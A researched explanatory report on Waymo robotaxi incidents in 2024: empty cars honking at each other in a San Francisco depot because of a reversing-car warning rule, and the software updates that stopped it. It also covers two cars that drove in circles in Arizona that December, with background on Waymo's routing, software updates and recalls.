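# Waymo robotaxis that circled and honked, 2024 and 2025

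## How a Waymo car picks its route, sounds its horn and gets new software

Waymo, the self-driving-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are driverless cars that people hail with an app. In the summer of 2024, empty Waymo cars honked at each other at night in a San Francisco parking lot. That December, one Waymo car circled a parking lot in Scottsdale, Arizona, with its passenger inside, and another circled a roundabout empty. Nobody was injured in these episodes, but news outlets around the world reported them.

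Waymo has explained why its cars honked, but it has not published a cause for the loops. Any explanation of the loops has to rely on how the cars work in general, which Waymo has only partly described.

Waymo had little competition at the time. General Motors' Cruise had pulled its fleet off the streets after its handling of an accident in autumn 2023, and Amazon's Zoox had yet to carry the public, as Fortune (2024) reported that August. Waymo's own service grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*) to about 150,000 by late 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026. Waymo has announced no higher figure since, and in November 2026 a spokesperson still put it at "over half a million trips each week". The forecasting site FutureSearch, which collected these announcements, guesses that the true number is now between 550,000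 and 700,000, mainly because the cars' weekly mileage has kept rising. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026, up from roughly 1,200 at the end of 2024.

### From request to drop-off

When a rider orders a Waymo car, the map shows a green line for the car's route to the rider and a blue line for the route to the destination, according to Waymo's help page. Software called the route planner chooses the roads and lanes for these routes. Waymo compares this to typing an address into a navigation app.

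A textbook route planner divides the road network into short lane segments, scores each one by time or difficulty, and searches for the connected sequence with the lowest total from start to finish. Waymo has not published its scores, but it warns riders that the best route for its cars may differ from the one a human driver would take, for instance because the car is avoiding a busy intersection. According to a copy of Waymo's job advert *Software Engineer, Planner, Route and Motion Generation*, the company prefers applicants who know search algorithms or optimisation. It wants them to improve both "onboard and offboard routing decisions", so apparently some routing decisions are made in the car and some on computers elsewhere.

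The car plans its route using a map that Waymo makes in advance. Waymo (2020) described recording lane widths, bicycle lanes, lanes that change direction with the traffic, and which dips in the kerb are driveways that a car might come out of. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map "another input" alongside the sensors. Because the permanent features are already stored, the onboard computer can devote its processing to whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

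A moving Waymo car tracks its surroundings with cameras, radar, microphones and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE has 29 cameras, according to the company's hardware page. Waymo calls the whole package of sensors, computers and software the Waymo Driver. The software uses the sensor readings to work out which objects are nearby (perception) and what other cars, cyclists and pedestrians will probably do next (prediction). The motion planner then chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. This cycle repeats until the car pulls over at its destination.

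Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cycle. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar readings into a picture of objects and their properties. A slower one is a vision-language model, which is related to the models behind chatbots and takes in images as well as text. Waymo used Google's Gemini to train it to interpret rare and confusing scenes. Both components send their output to what Waymo calls the World Decoder, which predicts how other road users will behave and generates paths for the car to follow. The full-sized models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and installs those.

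A separate validation layer checks every trajectory before the car follows it. In the 2026 post, Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" against any path that would break a physical limit or a traffic law, or risk a collision.

These are Waymo's descriptions of how its cars are designed to work, and the cars do not always work that way. In one example from that 2026 post, the vision-language model is supposed to help when a police officer directs traffic by hand. Three months later, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to manual traffic control. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer.

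### When the route and the next few seconds disagree

The route planner deals with the whole trip and the motion planner with the stretch of road just ahead, so the two can conflict. Suppose the route leaves a roundabout by the second exit, but a van is blocking that exit and the motion planner finds no safe path past it. The car can stop and wait, or it can continue around the roundabout. If it continues, it is no longer on the planned route, and the route planner has to find a new one from the car's current position.

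Rerouting is usually unremarkable. Waymo tells riders on its help page to expect a new route when the car misses a turn or when traffic keeps it out of a shared turn lane. The fare stays the same because Waymo bases it on the most direct route. The car can also change route because of something it detects ahead. In an example Waymo gave in 2025, a vehicle is burning on the road. The lanes past it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can produce a signal that prompts the car to go another way or turn round.

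Waymo has not published how the software settles this kind of disagreement. It also has not made public how long a car waits at a blocked exit before giving up on it, or whether the next route accounts for the failed attempt. Both would matter a great deal for a car that keeps circling.

Neither the 2025 post nor the 2026 one mentions a separate route planner. The evidence that routing is a separate task comes from the help page and from two job adverts, the routing one and Waymo's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Vehicle Compliance Reasoning*, which is for a team in charge of "high-level motion planning". Waymo slides by Vincent Vanhoucke show one way routing and motion planning might connect. A router gives a coarse command, such as "turn left" or "go straight", to a large model called EMMA, which turns the command and camera images into trajectories. Waymo's researchers wrote that EMMA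 had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computation. It was a research prototype, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out, so the slides only hint at how the cars on the road work.

Waymo published the detailed posts a year or more after the loops. In October 2024, after the honking but two months before the loops, Waymo (2024) was still presenting this architecture as its "next generation" of models, so the cars that circled may have run on something older. The 2024 text also describes the general sequence of perceiving, predicting and planning, so it is safe to assume that those cars followed it. Jones (2025) wrote in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo's December 2025 post revealed "a little more" of how its system works, which seems a fair description.

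### The horn, and cars with nobody in them

A Waymo robotaxi has no driver, so its software controls the horn as well as the steering and brakes. Waymo also has not disclosed which part of the software decides to honk. A diagram in Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), labels the model's outputs "driving actions" and predictions, but does not show whether a honk is a driving action or comes from separate code. The two technical posts do not mention the horn. The only trigger relevant here is the reversing-car honk rule, which sounds the horn when another vehicle backs up too close to the car.

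Robotaxis do much of their driving without a passenger. After a drop-off, the car may head straight for the next pickup, or it may reposition, which means driving somewhere to wait, charge or be nearer to expected demand. It also drives itself inside depots, the lots where robotaxis park, wait or charge between rides. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data that Waymo reports to California's regulator. Waymo cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, and 47.9% of those miles were without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard cannot tell from the data why the share rose, but suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been preparing for new territory, or that it may have spread its cars less efficiently while its freeway service was only partly back.

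The same software drives an empty car, but nobody is inside to notice if something odd happens. Waymo has remote staff: rider support talks to passengers, and fleet response answers requests from the Waymo Driver for guidance in unclear situations. An empty car can still get into serious trouble. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. The event led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026).

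### Ordinary updates and recalls

Waymo changes how its cars behave by updating their software, and it needs no customer's consent because it owns every car. In the process described in Waymo's 2025 post, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the cars' logs. Waymo generates better alternatives for each flagged event, retrains the Driver on them, tests the result in simulation, and releases it once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Feedback from riders and neighbours goes into the same process, according to the 2026 post.

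New software does not reach every Waymo car on the same day. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that a release dated 7 November 2024 had reached the entire fleet by 26 December. The fleet was presumably running a mixture of old and new software for much of December, when the two cars circled. This overlap is not evidence that the software caused the circling. The recall report concerns collisions with gates and does not mention loops.

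A recall is a legal step that goes through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The manufacturer files a report describing the defect, the safety risk, the number of vehicles involved, the history of the problem and the remedy, and NHTSA publishes it. An ordinary software update involves no such report. For privately owned cars, a recall usually means a letter to the owner and a visit to a dealer. Waymo's cars have no private owners to notify, and the remedy may be only a software update.

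The fix in a recall may even be software that the cars already have, and the gates recall is the clearest case. Waymo cars had run into gates, chains and similar barriers. The recall report refers to 16 such collisions, none with injuries. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024, and the November release completed the fix. On 1 May 2025, four months after the last car had received it, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the old version "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The recall covered 1,212 cars, none of which needed further work.

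Sometimes Waymo decides on a recall before it installs the new software. In spring 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones, first in Phoenix and then around San Francisco. The company restricted freeway driving, decided on a recall on 8 June and installed the new software between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The remedy also changed operations, including by giving remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered such a zone. But cars entered another construction zone in November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo filed its next recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, while it was still working on the remedy.

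A software update can also create a fault. Waymo cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and for a long time it caused no known trouble around school buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then classified themselves as blocking it and drove past to clear the road. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent out a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule, which took from 5 to 17 November to reach all 3,067 affected cars. Waymo decided on a recall in December, again after the fix. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked because, as The Straits Times reported,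 most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had declared the remedy in place.

The recall reports on gates, school buses and construction zones don't mention honking or driving in circles. A recall requires a safety risk, and noise at four in the morning is hard to classify as one. Waymo can change such behaviour in an ordinary software release without publicly reporting what was wrong or when each car got the correction.

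## The honking parking lot in San Francisco, 2024

Waymo fixed the honking in San Francisco with ordinary software updates, so it never had to file a recall report. Most of what the public knows comes from Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli, Waymo product director Vishay Nihalani, and people who lived next to the lot.

The lot is near the corner of Second and Harrison streets in the South of Market district. The local news site SFist gave its address as 350 Second Street. The property blog SocketSite reported that a developer once planned a 297-room hotel there and hoped to open it by mid-2020. In 2024 the site was still a parking lot, and baseball fans used it on Giants game days.

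Waymo's cars arrived on 28 July, about a month after the company dropped its waiting list and opened the San Francisco service to everyone. DeMattia dates that change to 25 June in *Waymo Robotaxis Keep Waking Up Neighbors With 4 AM Honking Spree* (2024). Sophia Tung, who lived next door, told The Verge that Waymo took over part of the lot on 28 July and the rest later (*A nightly Waymo robotaxi parking lot honkfest is waking San Francisco neighbors*).

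### What the neighbours heard

Christopher Cherry, who lived in the building beside the lot, told NBC Bay Area that the noise began with "a couple of honks here and there" (*San Francisco neighbors say repeated Waymo honking is keeping them up*). He said it got worse as more cars came, and was worst around 4 a.m. and during the evening rush hour. On Thursday 8 August, while working from home, he documented more than a dozen separate bouts of honking.

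Russell Pofsky, another neighbour, said the cars honked about once every four seconds. He told The New York Times, in a passage that World Culture Pictorial reposted, that he had lain awake from about 5 a.m. one Tuesday "in disbelief of what is actually happening". Tung told the newspaper that much of the noise came when the cars left at about 2 a.m. and returned at about 4:30. She told The Verge that the honking could last up to an hour at a time.

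These times are consistent if the lot emptied and filled more than once a day. According to Tung's notes for viewers, the evening return began between 7 and 9 p.m. from Sunday to Thursday, and between 11 p.m. and midnight on Fridays and Saturdays. So some cars apparently came in after the evening's work, went out again in the early hours and came back before dawn. Each time, dozens of cars manoeuvred in a small space under people's windows.

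The neighbours objected to the honking rather than to the cars themselves. Cherry had looked forward to the cars because he expected more security and quiet. Randol White, who lived in a nearby condominium, had ridden in Waymo cars several times. As a long-time bicycle commuter, he found them safer to share a road with than human drivers. He had thought the honking was funny for a while, but "I don't find it funny anymore," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*.

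White was most frustrated that he had nobody to complain to, because the cars were empty and he couldn't ask a driver to stop honking. White and Cherry both reported the noise to Waymo and were still waiting for an answer when they spoke to reporters.

On Saturday 10 August, Waymo told the press it knew that in some scenarios its cars "may briefly honk while navigating our parking lots", and said it had found the cause and was working on a fix. White told the Los Angeles Times that honking several times a day, at all hours of the day and night, was "not briefly".

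### Tung's livestream

Tung, a software engineer, told The New York Times that she had been waking before dawn since the cars arrived. The Star also ran the report, as *Endless honking of Waymo’s driverless taxis wakes a neighbourhood* (2024). She began streaming the lot on YouTube around the clock on 5 August, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, a report by the San Francisco station KRON. She ran the stream from a small computer she had lying around and fitted a cereal box round the webcam to cut the glare. KRON later counted two cameras.

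She called it "LoFi Waymo Hip Hop Radio Self Driving Taxi Depot Shenanigans To Relax/Study To" and played lo-fi hip-hop over the video, mellow music that many students listen to while they work. The title was a joke about LoFi Girl, a popular YouTube channel that plays this music. People as far away as Europe watched, many of them presumably because they found it funny to see empty cars honking at one another.

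The stream also gave the neighbours a record of the noise. Before it began, residents could only describe the honking or send Waymo a minute-long clip. Several journalists used the stream to look up what had happened in the lot at 4 a.m. on a given night, and later reports that the honking had stopped, and then that it had started again, relied on it.

Tung believed that publicity got Waymo's attention. She told NBC Bay Area that the residents had together made "so big of a media kerfuffle" that the company had to respond, and she credited it with acting quickly after that. She may well be right, since Waymo had been receiving complaints since July without replying. But on 10 August, five days after the stream began, Waymo said it knew the cause, and it has not disclosed when its engineers started on the problem.

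### What set off the horn

Bonelli explained the honking around 13 August, in a statement that The Verge printed in full in *Waymo released a software update to solve its San Francisco “honkfest”*. Waymo had recently added a feature to prevent low-speed bumps by making its cars honk "if other cars get too close while reversing toward us". He said the feature had worked very well in the city, but Waymo "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

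Several news reports described the reversing-car honk rule more loosely than Bonelli did. Kothari (2024), in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other*, wrote that the cars honk when any vehicle or object comes too close, and The New York Times wrote that they honk when they near other vehicles and then change direction. Bonelli's narrower version is more believable, because a car that honked at everything close to it could hardly drive in city traffic, where something is nearly always close. It also matches the residents' videos, in which Waymo cars file into the lot and the honking appears to start when one of them tries to back into a space.

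Nihalani later explained the purpose of the honking in an interview that ABC7 News covered. He said Waymo wanted fewer collisions of every kind, including those in which its own car is not at fault. A driver who backs into a stationary robotaxi still dents it and may hurt a passenger. A honk may alert the driver in time to stop.

Kothari embedded a video of the rule working as Waymo intended. A Waymo car is waiting at a red light when a garbage truck in front of it starts to reverse, and the car honks. The honk warns the truck driver, who may not have known that anything was behind. The encounter is also brief, and the two vehicles probably never meet again.

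The same rule also applies in a depot, where the parking bays are tight. A returning car finds an empty bay and backs into it. The Waymo cars parked on either side and across the aisle still have their sensors and software running, ready for the next ride. The reversing car comes close to one or more of them, and under the rule this can trigger the horn of each car that detects a vehicle backing towards it.

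The honk achieves very little. A human driver might have missed the parked car, but the Waymo Driver sees all round the vehicle and has presumably already detected the cars nearby. The reversing car also still needs to park, so if it pulls forward to straighten up and tries again, it reverses towards the same cars and the rule applies again. Waymo has not said whether its cars change what they do when they detect a horn.

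A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that every running Waymo car within range honks once each time another car tries to back into a bay. The number of honks is then the number of arriving cars, times the attempts each one makes, times the number of cars within range. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | Cars reversing | Attempts per car | Waymo cars in range | Honks |
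| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A truck backs towards one Waymo on a street | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cars return to a half-empty lot | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cars return to a fairly full lot | 30 | 2 | 3 | 180 |
| Cars return to a crowded lot | 30 | 5 | 6 | 900 |

An hour with 180 honks averages one every 20 seconds. Pofsky's rate of one every four seconds would take 900 honks an hour, which requires a lot of shuffling and many cars in range. Perhaps he was describing the worst few minutes, or perhaps a single car honked more than once per manoeuvre.

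Doubling the number of cars in the lot can produce four times the honking or more. There are twice as many arrivals, and each arriving car probably needs more attempts to fit into a bay because more cars are parked nearby. This agrees with Cherry's account that the nuisance began with a few honks and became unbearable as the lot filled up.

It may also explain why Waymo did not anticipate the problem. A test on city streets would have shown the rule working well, in the situation described in the first row. Even the depot logs might not have caused alarm, because each entry would have recorded a vehicle backing up, a honk and no collision, as the engineers hoped. Waymo spoke of its "parking lots" in the plural, so cars may also have been honking in other depots, where nobody lived above them. These are guesses, since Waymo has published nothing about how it tested the feature.

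### A rule with a history

The idea of honking at a reversing vehicle dates back to at least May 2016, when Google's self-driving car project, renamed Waymo later that year, devoted part of its monthly report to teaching cars to honk. The report is still on Waymo's blog as *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016).

The project's engineers wanted its cars to honk only when it made driving safer for everyone. The software checked for situations in which a honk might alert another driver, such as a car swerving into the lane or backing out of a blind driveway. The engineers' main difficulty was false alarms, such as honking at a car facing the wrong way in the middle of a three-point turn because it looks much like one about to drive down the wrong side of the road.

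Early in training, the horn sounded only inside the test car, so that mistakes would not confuse anyone outside. The test drivers noted whether each honk was appropriate, and the engineers used these notes to refine the software. Once it had improved, they let the horn sound outside the car.

By then the cars had more than one kind of honk. They used a single loud, sustained honk in urgent situations, and might sound "two short, quieter pips as a friendly heads up" when a vehicle was slowly reversing towards them.

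It is odd that Bonelli called the feature recent, since the 2016 cars already had it. Those cars were prototypes with test drivers on board, and Waymo may have dropped the behaviour and brought it back, or rebuilt it with a wider trigger. Waymo has not explained the gap or disclosed whether the cars at Second and Harrison were using the friendly pips. The New York Times reported "honks and beeps", so some of the sounds may have been gentler than others, but the neighbours would still have heard hundreds of them at 4 a.m.

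The 2016 training method also had a limitation. Test drivers judged honks one at a time, and a single honk at a car backing towards you is nearly always defensible. The published account of the training did not address how many honks per hour are acceptable in one place. The project did write that it hoped its cars would learn to predict how other drivers respond to a beep. A car with that ability might have predicted that honking at another robotaxi would change nothing, but Waymo has not announced that it built one.

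Besides the horn, Waymo (2023) described other external audio alerts for its cars, including one for when someone comes too close and blocks the car from moving, and one that lets people nearby know the car is rerouting. These alerts suit a pedestrian in front of the car, but a horn is better for a truck driver with the windows up, which is presumably why Waymo used it to warn reversing drivers.

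### What California allows a horn to do

Under section 27001 of California's Vehicle Code, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, drivers must sound the horn when it is "reasonably necessary to insure safe operation". They may not use it for anything else, except as a theft alarm. Honking to greet a neighbour is therefore illegal. Honking at a driver who has not noticed a green light may also be illegal, a question that a reader put to the local paper Sun News.

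A driver who had received a citation challenged the rule in court, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for California in *Porter v. Martinez* (2023), with one of the three judges dissenting.

Waymo's feature is lawful in principle, because it honks only to warn of a possible collision. That is harder to argue for the honking at the depot. Whether a warning is reasonably necessary depends on whether it can make anyone safer, which is doubtful when the same software drives both cars and both can detect each other. However, each car's software could not identify the vehicle backing towards it as a Waymo, so every warning was reasonable given the information it had.

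In a post that SFist reproduced, one critic called the honking a public nuisance, said it could be grounds for a legal challenge to Waymo's depots, and tagged city, state and federal agencies. Press coverage mentions no citation or lawsuit over the lot.

The code also helps to explain why people so high up lost sleep. According to the Sun News column, a horn on a car in traffic must be audible from at least 200 feet away under normal conditions, though it may not be unreasonably loud or harsh. Tung lived on the 13th floor, roughly 130 feet above the lot at about ten feet a storey, and in the middle of the night there was little other noise to mask the horns.

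### The update of 13 August

In his statement of about 13 August, Bonelli explained the cause of the honking and said Waymo had updated the software, so its cars "should keep the noise down for our neighbors moving forward". He did not say what the update changed.

For a few days, the honking seemed to be over. *Honking in parking lots at night*, from the German technology site heise online, reported that Tung's stream showed the cars driving about chaotically at 4:04 a.m. but not honking. On Friday 16 August, IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* (2024) reported that calm had returned, then covered Waymo's expansion plans.

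By then the neighbours knew that the update had not gone so smoothly. Tung wrote to The Verge that on the first night after it, several cars missed the parking lot and drove into a cul-de-sac next to her building, where they queued and started honking. The Verge saw a video of this and described it in *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*.

Nobody has explained why a change to the horn would make cars miss a parking lot. Perhaps it didn't, and the lot was full or the cars had a separate routing problem. Or Waymo may have had to redefine the lot in its map so that the software wouldn't honk there, and disrupted the cars' routing in the process. The honking is easier to explain. A car that enters a dead end has to turn round, which in a narrow street usually means reversing, and the Waymo cars behind it honked as it backed towards them.

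Waymo then "disabled the cul de sac completely", in Tung's words, and held an ice cream social for the neighbours. Two quiet days followed. Disabling a street sounds like a change to where the cars may drive, which would have prevented a repeat there without fixing the cause of the honking.

Early one morning that weekend, the cars honked again. So many had come back at once that a line formed in the street outside the lot. One car reversed towards the cars waiting behind it. The next car honked and backed away, which brought it too close to the car behind, and that one did the same. The Verge called it a chain reaction. In a line of ten cars, one reversing car could set off nine honks.

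Most reports date the honking to 4 a.m. on Saturday 17 August. The Verge's article implies Sunday the 18th, since it refers to "early this morning" and to an interview the next day, a Monday. The cars may have honked on both mornings, or one of the reports may have the day wrong.

The cul-de-sac and the queue give the best clue to what the update did. The cars were quiet inside the lot but honked just outside it. The Verge concluded that the update had placed restrictions only on the lot, so cars in the roadway could still honk. This fits the evidence well, although Waymo did not confirm it. The videos from the first two weeks showed a problem inside the lot, and turning the horn off there would have been the natural fix. But the honking came from crowds of reversing Waymo cars, which moved into the street when the lot was full.

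A year earlier, Waymo had written that a single software update can sometimes solve a problem that was challenging only weeks before, and gave the example of cars that had trouble with heavy fog in San Francisco. The parking lot problem took longer to solve. Waymo had now made two changes, including the closure of the cul-de-sac, and needed to make another.

### Nihalani on the livestream

Nihalani, Waymo's director of product management and operations, agreed to answer questions on Tung's livestream on Monday 19 August at 2:30 p.m. local time. Tung collected questions from viewers in a spreadsheet, according to The Verge's *Waymo’s director of product management and operations will join the ‘honkfest’ livestream*. An NBC Bay Area reporter, who watched from her home, had not seen the questions in advance. When the station asked Waymo for comment that day, a spokesperson told it to watch the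 stream.

Nihalani apologised for the honking as hundreds of people watched, and said that Waymo intended to be a good member of the communities where it operates. He said the feature made sense on public roads but had an unintended effect in the parking lots. According to NBC Bay Area, the company essentially said that the cars honked at each other because they did not recognise one another as Waymos, and so treated each other as they would cars with human drivers.

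He also announced that Waymo had issued another update, the technology site TechCrunch reported in *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)*. News accounts of the fix differ. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reported that all the taxis had received the update and no longer honked when near each other, which suggests a rule that applied everywhere. NBC Bay Area reported "a couple of" fixes that stopped the cars honking at each other in and around this one lot. KRON wrote that upgraded software would solve the problem, as if the fix were still to come.

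NBC Bay Area's version is the most likely. According to ABC7 News, Waymo also said in the interview that it would love to have a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles as the technology advances. If the cars could not yet recognise one another, the update could hardly have stopped them from honking specifically at other Waymo cars. Waymo more likely enlarged the quiet area to include the street outside or the approach to the lot. Engadget may still be right that every car received the new software, since a rule about one location can be installed on the whole fleet.

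The number of updates is uncertain. ABC7 News counted two changes that had "stopped the honking for a while", and KRON counted at least two updates before the honking resumed that weekend. The outlets may have counted the closure of the cul-de-sac as an update, or there may have been an update that nobody described.

Waymo never disclosed how close a reversing car had to come before the horn sounded, when it had introduced the feature, or whether the repairs covered its other depots. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo solved the problem or only moved it away from the one lot being filmed. Tung told NBC Bay Area that she was still a fan of the service but wished the company were a little more open about how its cars work.

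### Other ways to quiet the cars

Waymo could have fixed the rule in several ways, but each would have removed some of the protection the rule was meant to provide.

Silencing the horn inside depots is the simplest option. The software already tracks the car's location, so it only has to check that location against a list. Little is lost, because most of the vehicles moving in a depot are robotaxis that can detect each other. But people also work in depots, for instance to plug cars in, and a robotaxi there would not warn someone who backed a van or a manually driven car towards it. The weakness that mattered in August 2024 was the boundary. If Waymo extends the boundary to include a public street, the horn is also silenced where human drivers park and reverse, which is where it is useful.

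If Waymo cars didn't honk at each other, that would have solved the problem in the lot, the cul-de-sac and the queue, while keeping the rule for garbage trucks. The cars would need to recognise each other, for example by their roof sensors or by exchanging positions over the network. The only harmful error would be mistaking a human-driven car for a robotaxi, because the Waymo car would then stay silent when it should have honked. The change would also remove a potentially useful warning between Waymo cars. If one is really about to back into another, it has failed to detect the other car, and a honk could alert it, but only if it reacts to horns.

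A shorter trigger distance needs no list of places and no way to recognise other cars, but it gives drivers less warning everywhere. If a car is reversing at 3 miles an hour, or 4.4 feet a second, and the horn sounds when it is ten feet away, its driver has 2.3 seconds to react and brake. At three feet, the driver has 0.7 seconds, which is too little for most people. Even a three-foot trigger might not have kept the depot quiet for the neighbours, because cars in adjacent bays often stand closer together than that.

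Waymo could also have left the horn alone and made its cars reverse less. Cars that returned a few at a time would not have formed a queue, and cars that parked nose first would have had less reason to back up on arrival, though they would have had to reverse out later. These changes would have kept all of the horn's protection, but they would have been less efficient, since cars would have had to wait somewhere else or use more space. They also would not have stopped the cars from honking at a human driver who reversed in the lot.

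Of these, recognising other Waymo cars comes closest to addressing the cause of the problem, and Nihalani's remarks suggest that Waymo thought so too. It was also the only one the cars could not do in August 2024. The neighbours were tired and people were watching live, so a larger quiet area was a sensible stopgap.

### After the interview

The honking had stopped before Nihalani went on air. Tung said there was none on Sunday night, and reports of honking at the lot end after that weekend.

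In September, The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* described the cars still shuttling on and off Second Street below Tung's window, and reported that the noisy period had lasted two and a half weeks. Thousands of people a day were still visiting the stream to watch the cars park. It is unclear whether Waymo has kept the lot since then. Neighbours of its depots in Santa Monica later complained about the cars' reversing alarms.

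## Two cars that drove in circles, December 2024

There is much less evidence about the two cars that drove in circles in December 2024 than about the honking in San Francisco. A passenger filmed one car from the back seat, a passer-by filmed the other for a few seconds, and Waymo sent reporters short statements. In San Francisco, neighbours recorded the honking around the clock, and a Waymo director answered their questions on air.

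### Mike Johns's ride to the airport

On Monday 9 December 2024, Mike Johns took a Waymo car from Scottsdale, Arizona, to catch a flight home from Phoenix Sky Harbor airport. Johns is an artificial intelligence consultant from Inglewood, near Los Angeles. He had used Waymo once before, for a "very short ride" (Lake, 2025, *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*), and wanted to try it again.

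He got in and fastened his seat belt, and the car began to circle in a parking lot. He told CNN's Bacon, in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*, that he suspected a prank by the second loop. By the fourth he was getting dizzy because the car was turning in such a small area. He later wrote on LinkedIn that it had made eight circles.

A rider support agent spoke to Johns over the car's speakers, though he had not called for help. She said she had received a notification that the car "might be experiencing some routing issue". She told him she couldn't control the car and asked him to open the app. Then she said she was trying to pull it over, and the car's screens showed that it was pausing the ride and looking for a place to stop.

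Accounts differ on what ended the loop. Waymo said its agent "did help initiate maneuvers that helped resolve the issue", according to Ars Technica's *I’m getting dizzy*. Johns said he figured out a fix himself, according to KFSN's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025). The car then drove him to the airport.

Waymo put the delay at just over five minutes, and Johns estimated five to seven. Johns counted eight circles, which would be nearly 40 seconds each if they filled five minutes. That is slow for a tight circle, since even at 10 miles an hour a car covers about 550 feet in that time. The car may have been crawling, but Waymo was measuring how late the passenger was, so more likely some of the five minutes was spent pulling over and setting off again.

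Johns caught his flight, a spokesperson for him confirmed to Ars Technica. He had first written on LinkedIn that he missed it, then changed this to "almost", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025). Waymo did not charge him for the ride. The company said it had tried to reach him afterwards and left a voicemail, but Johns told Lake that he had received only the refund.

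### Which lot, and which Monday

News outlets put the circling car in three different parking lots. Fox Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot* and NBC DFW's *Waymo driverless robotaxi sends airport passenger spinning in circles* placed it in Scottsdale. *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor*, from the local station ABC15, also placed it there and described the spot as a roundabout inside a parking lot. Lake wrote that the car was in a Hertz lot. Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* placed it in the airport's own lot.

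The incident almost certainly happened in Scottsdale. Waymo told Ars Technica that the problem occurred near the pickup point, and Johns wrote on LinkedIn that it started as soon as he had buckled up. The BBC's *The slow but steady advance of driverless vehicles* reports that bystanders who watched him get in then watched the car go round and round.

Little evidence supports the airport version. Fox LA credited its information to Fox Business, which had placed the car in Scottsdale, so someone may have mistaken the car's destination for the place where it circled. However, KFSN reported that Johns suspected the airport's layout had confused the car. His suspicion is hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement, unless he meant the lot where he was picked up.

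The Hertz lot could also be in Scottsdale. Johns was a visitor on his way home, so he might have just returned a hire car at a branch there, although none of the reports mentions this.

Waymo gave the date of the incident as 9 December to Ars Technica, Fox Business and Blalock (2025), in *Waymo Stuck Driving in Circles, Sparks Safety Concerns*. That day was a Monday, which matches the video, where Johns asks why this is happening to him "on a Monday". Waymo gave the Los Angeles Times a vaguer date, "mid-December".

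Some of the later dates given for the ride are wrong. On Tuesday 7 January, KFSN reported that it was "last Monday", but by then the video had been on LinkedIn for about three weeks. Perez and Fioresi's report for the Los Angeles station KCAL, *Man nearly misses flight as self-driving Waymo taxi drives around parking lot*, dated the ride to "last week", which would be correct only if the report ran in mid-December.

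### The empty car in the roundabout

On Wednesday 11 December, two days after Johns's ride, X user Greggertruck posted a clip of a Waymo car going round a roundabout. He captioned it, "Sorry I'm late, my WAYMO did 37 laps in the roundabout".

Newser's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Can't Escape a Roundabout* (2024) pointed out that the clip is only a few seconds long. A lap of a small roundabout might take 10 or 15 seconds, so 37 laps would take about six to nine minutes, and the clip can show only a small part of that. Greggertruck may have counted the laps in person, but the caption, including the number, looks like a joke.

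The caption also suggests he was riding in the car, but Waymo said nobody was. The caption could still be true if the car was on its way to pick him up, but the press coverage has no interview with him.

Even so, Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times* soon reported the number without qualification, and Gizmodo's *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight* later gave it as "at least 37". Hill, on the news site The Driven, mentioned reports that Waymo engineers had rescued the car after its 37th loop, but Jalopnik wrote that it was unclear how the looping had ended.

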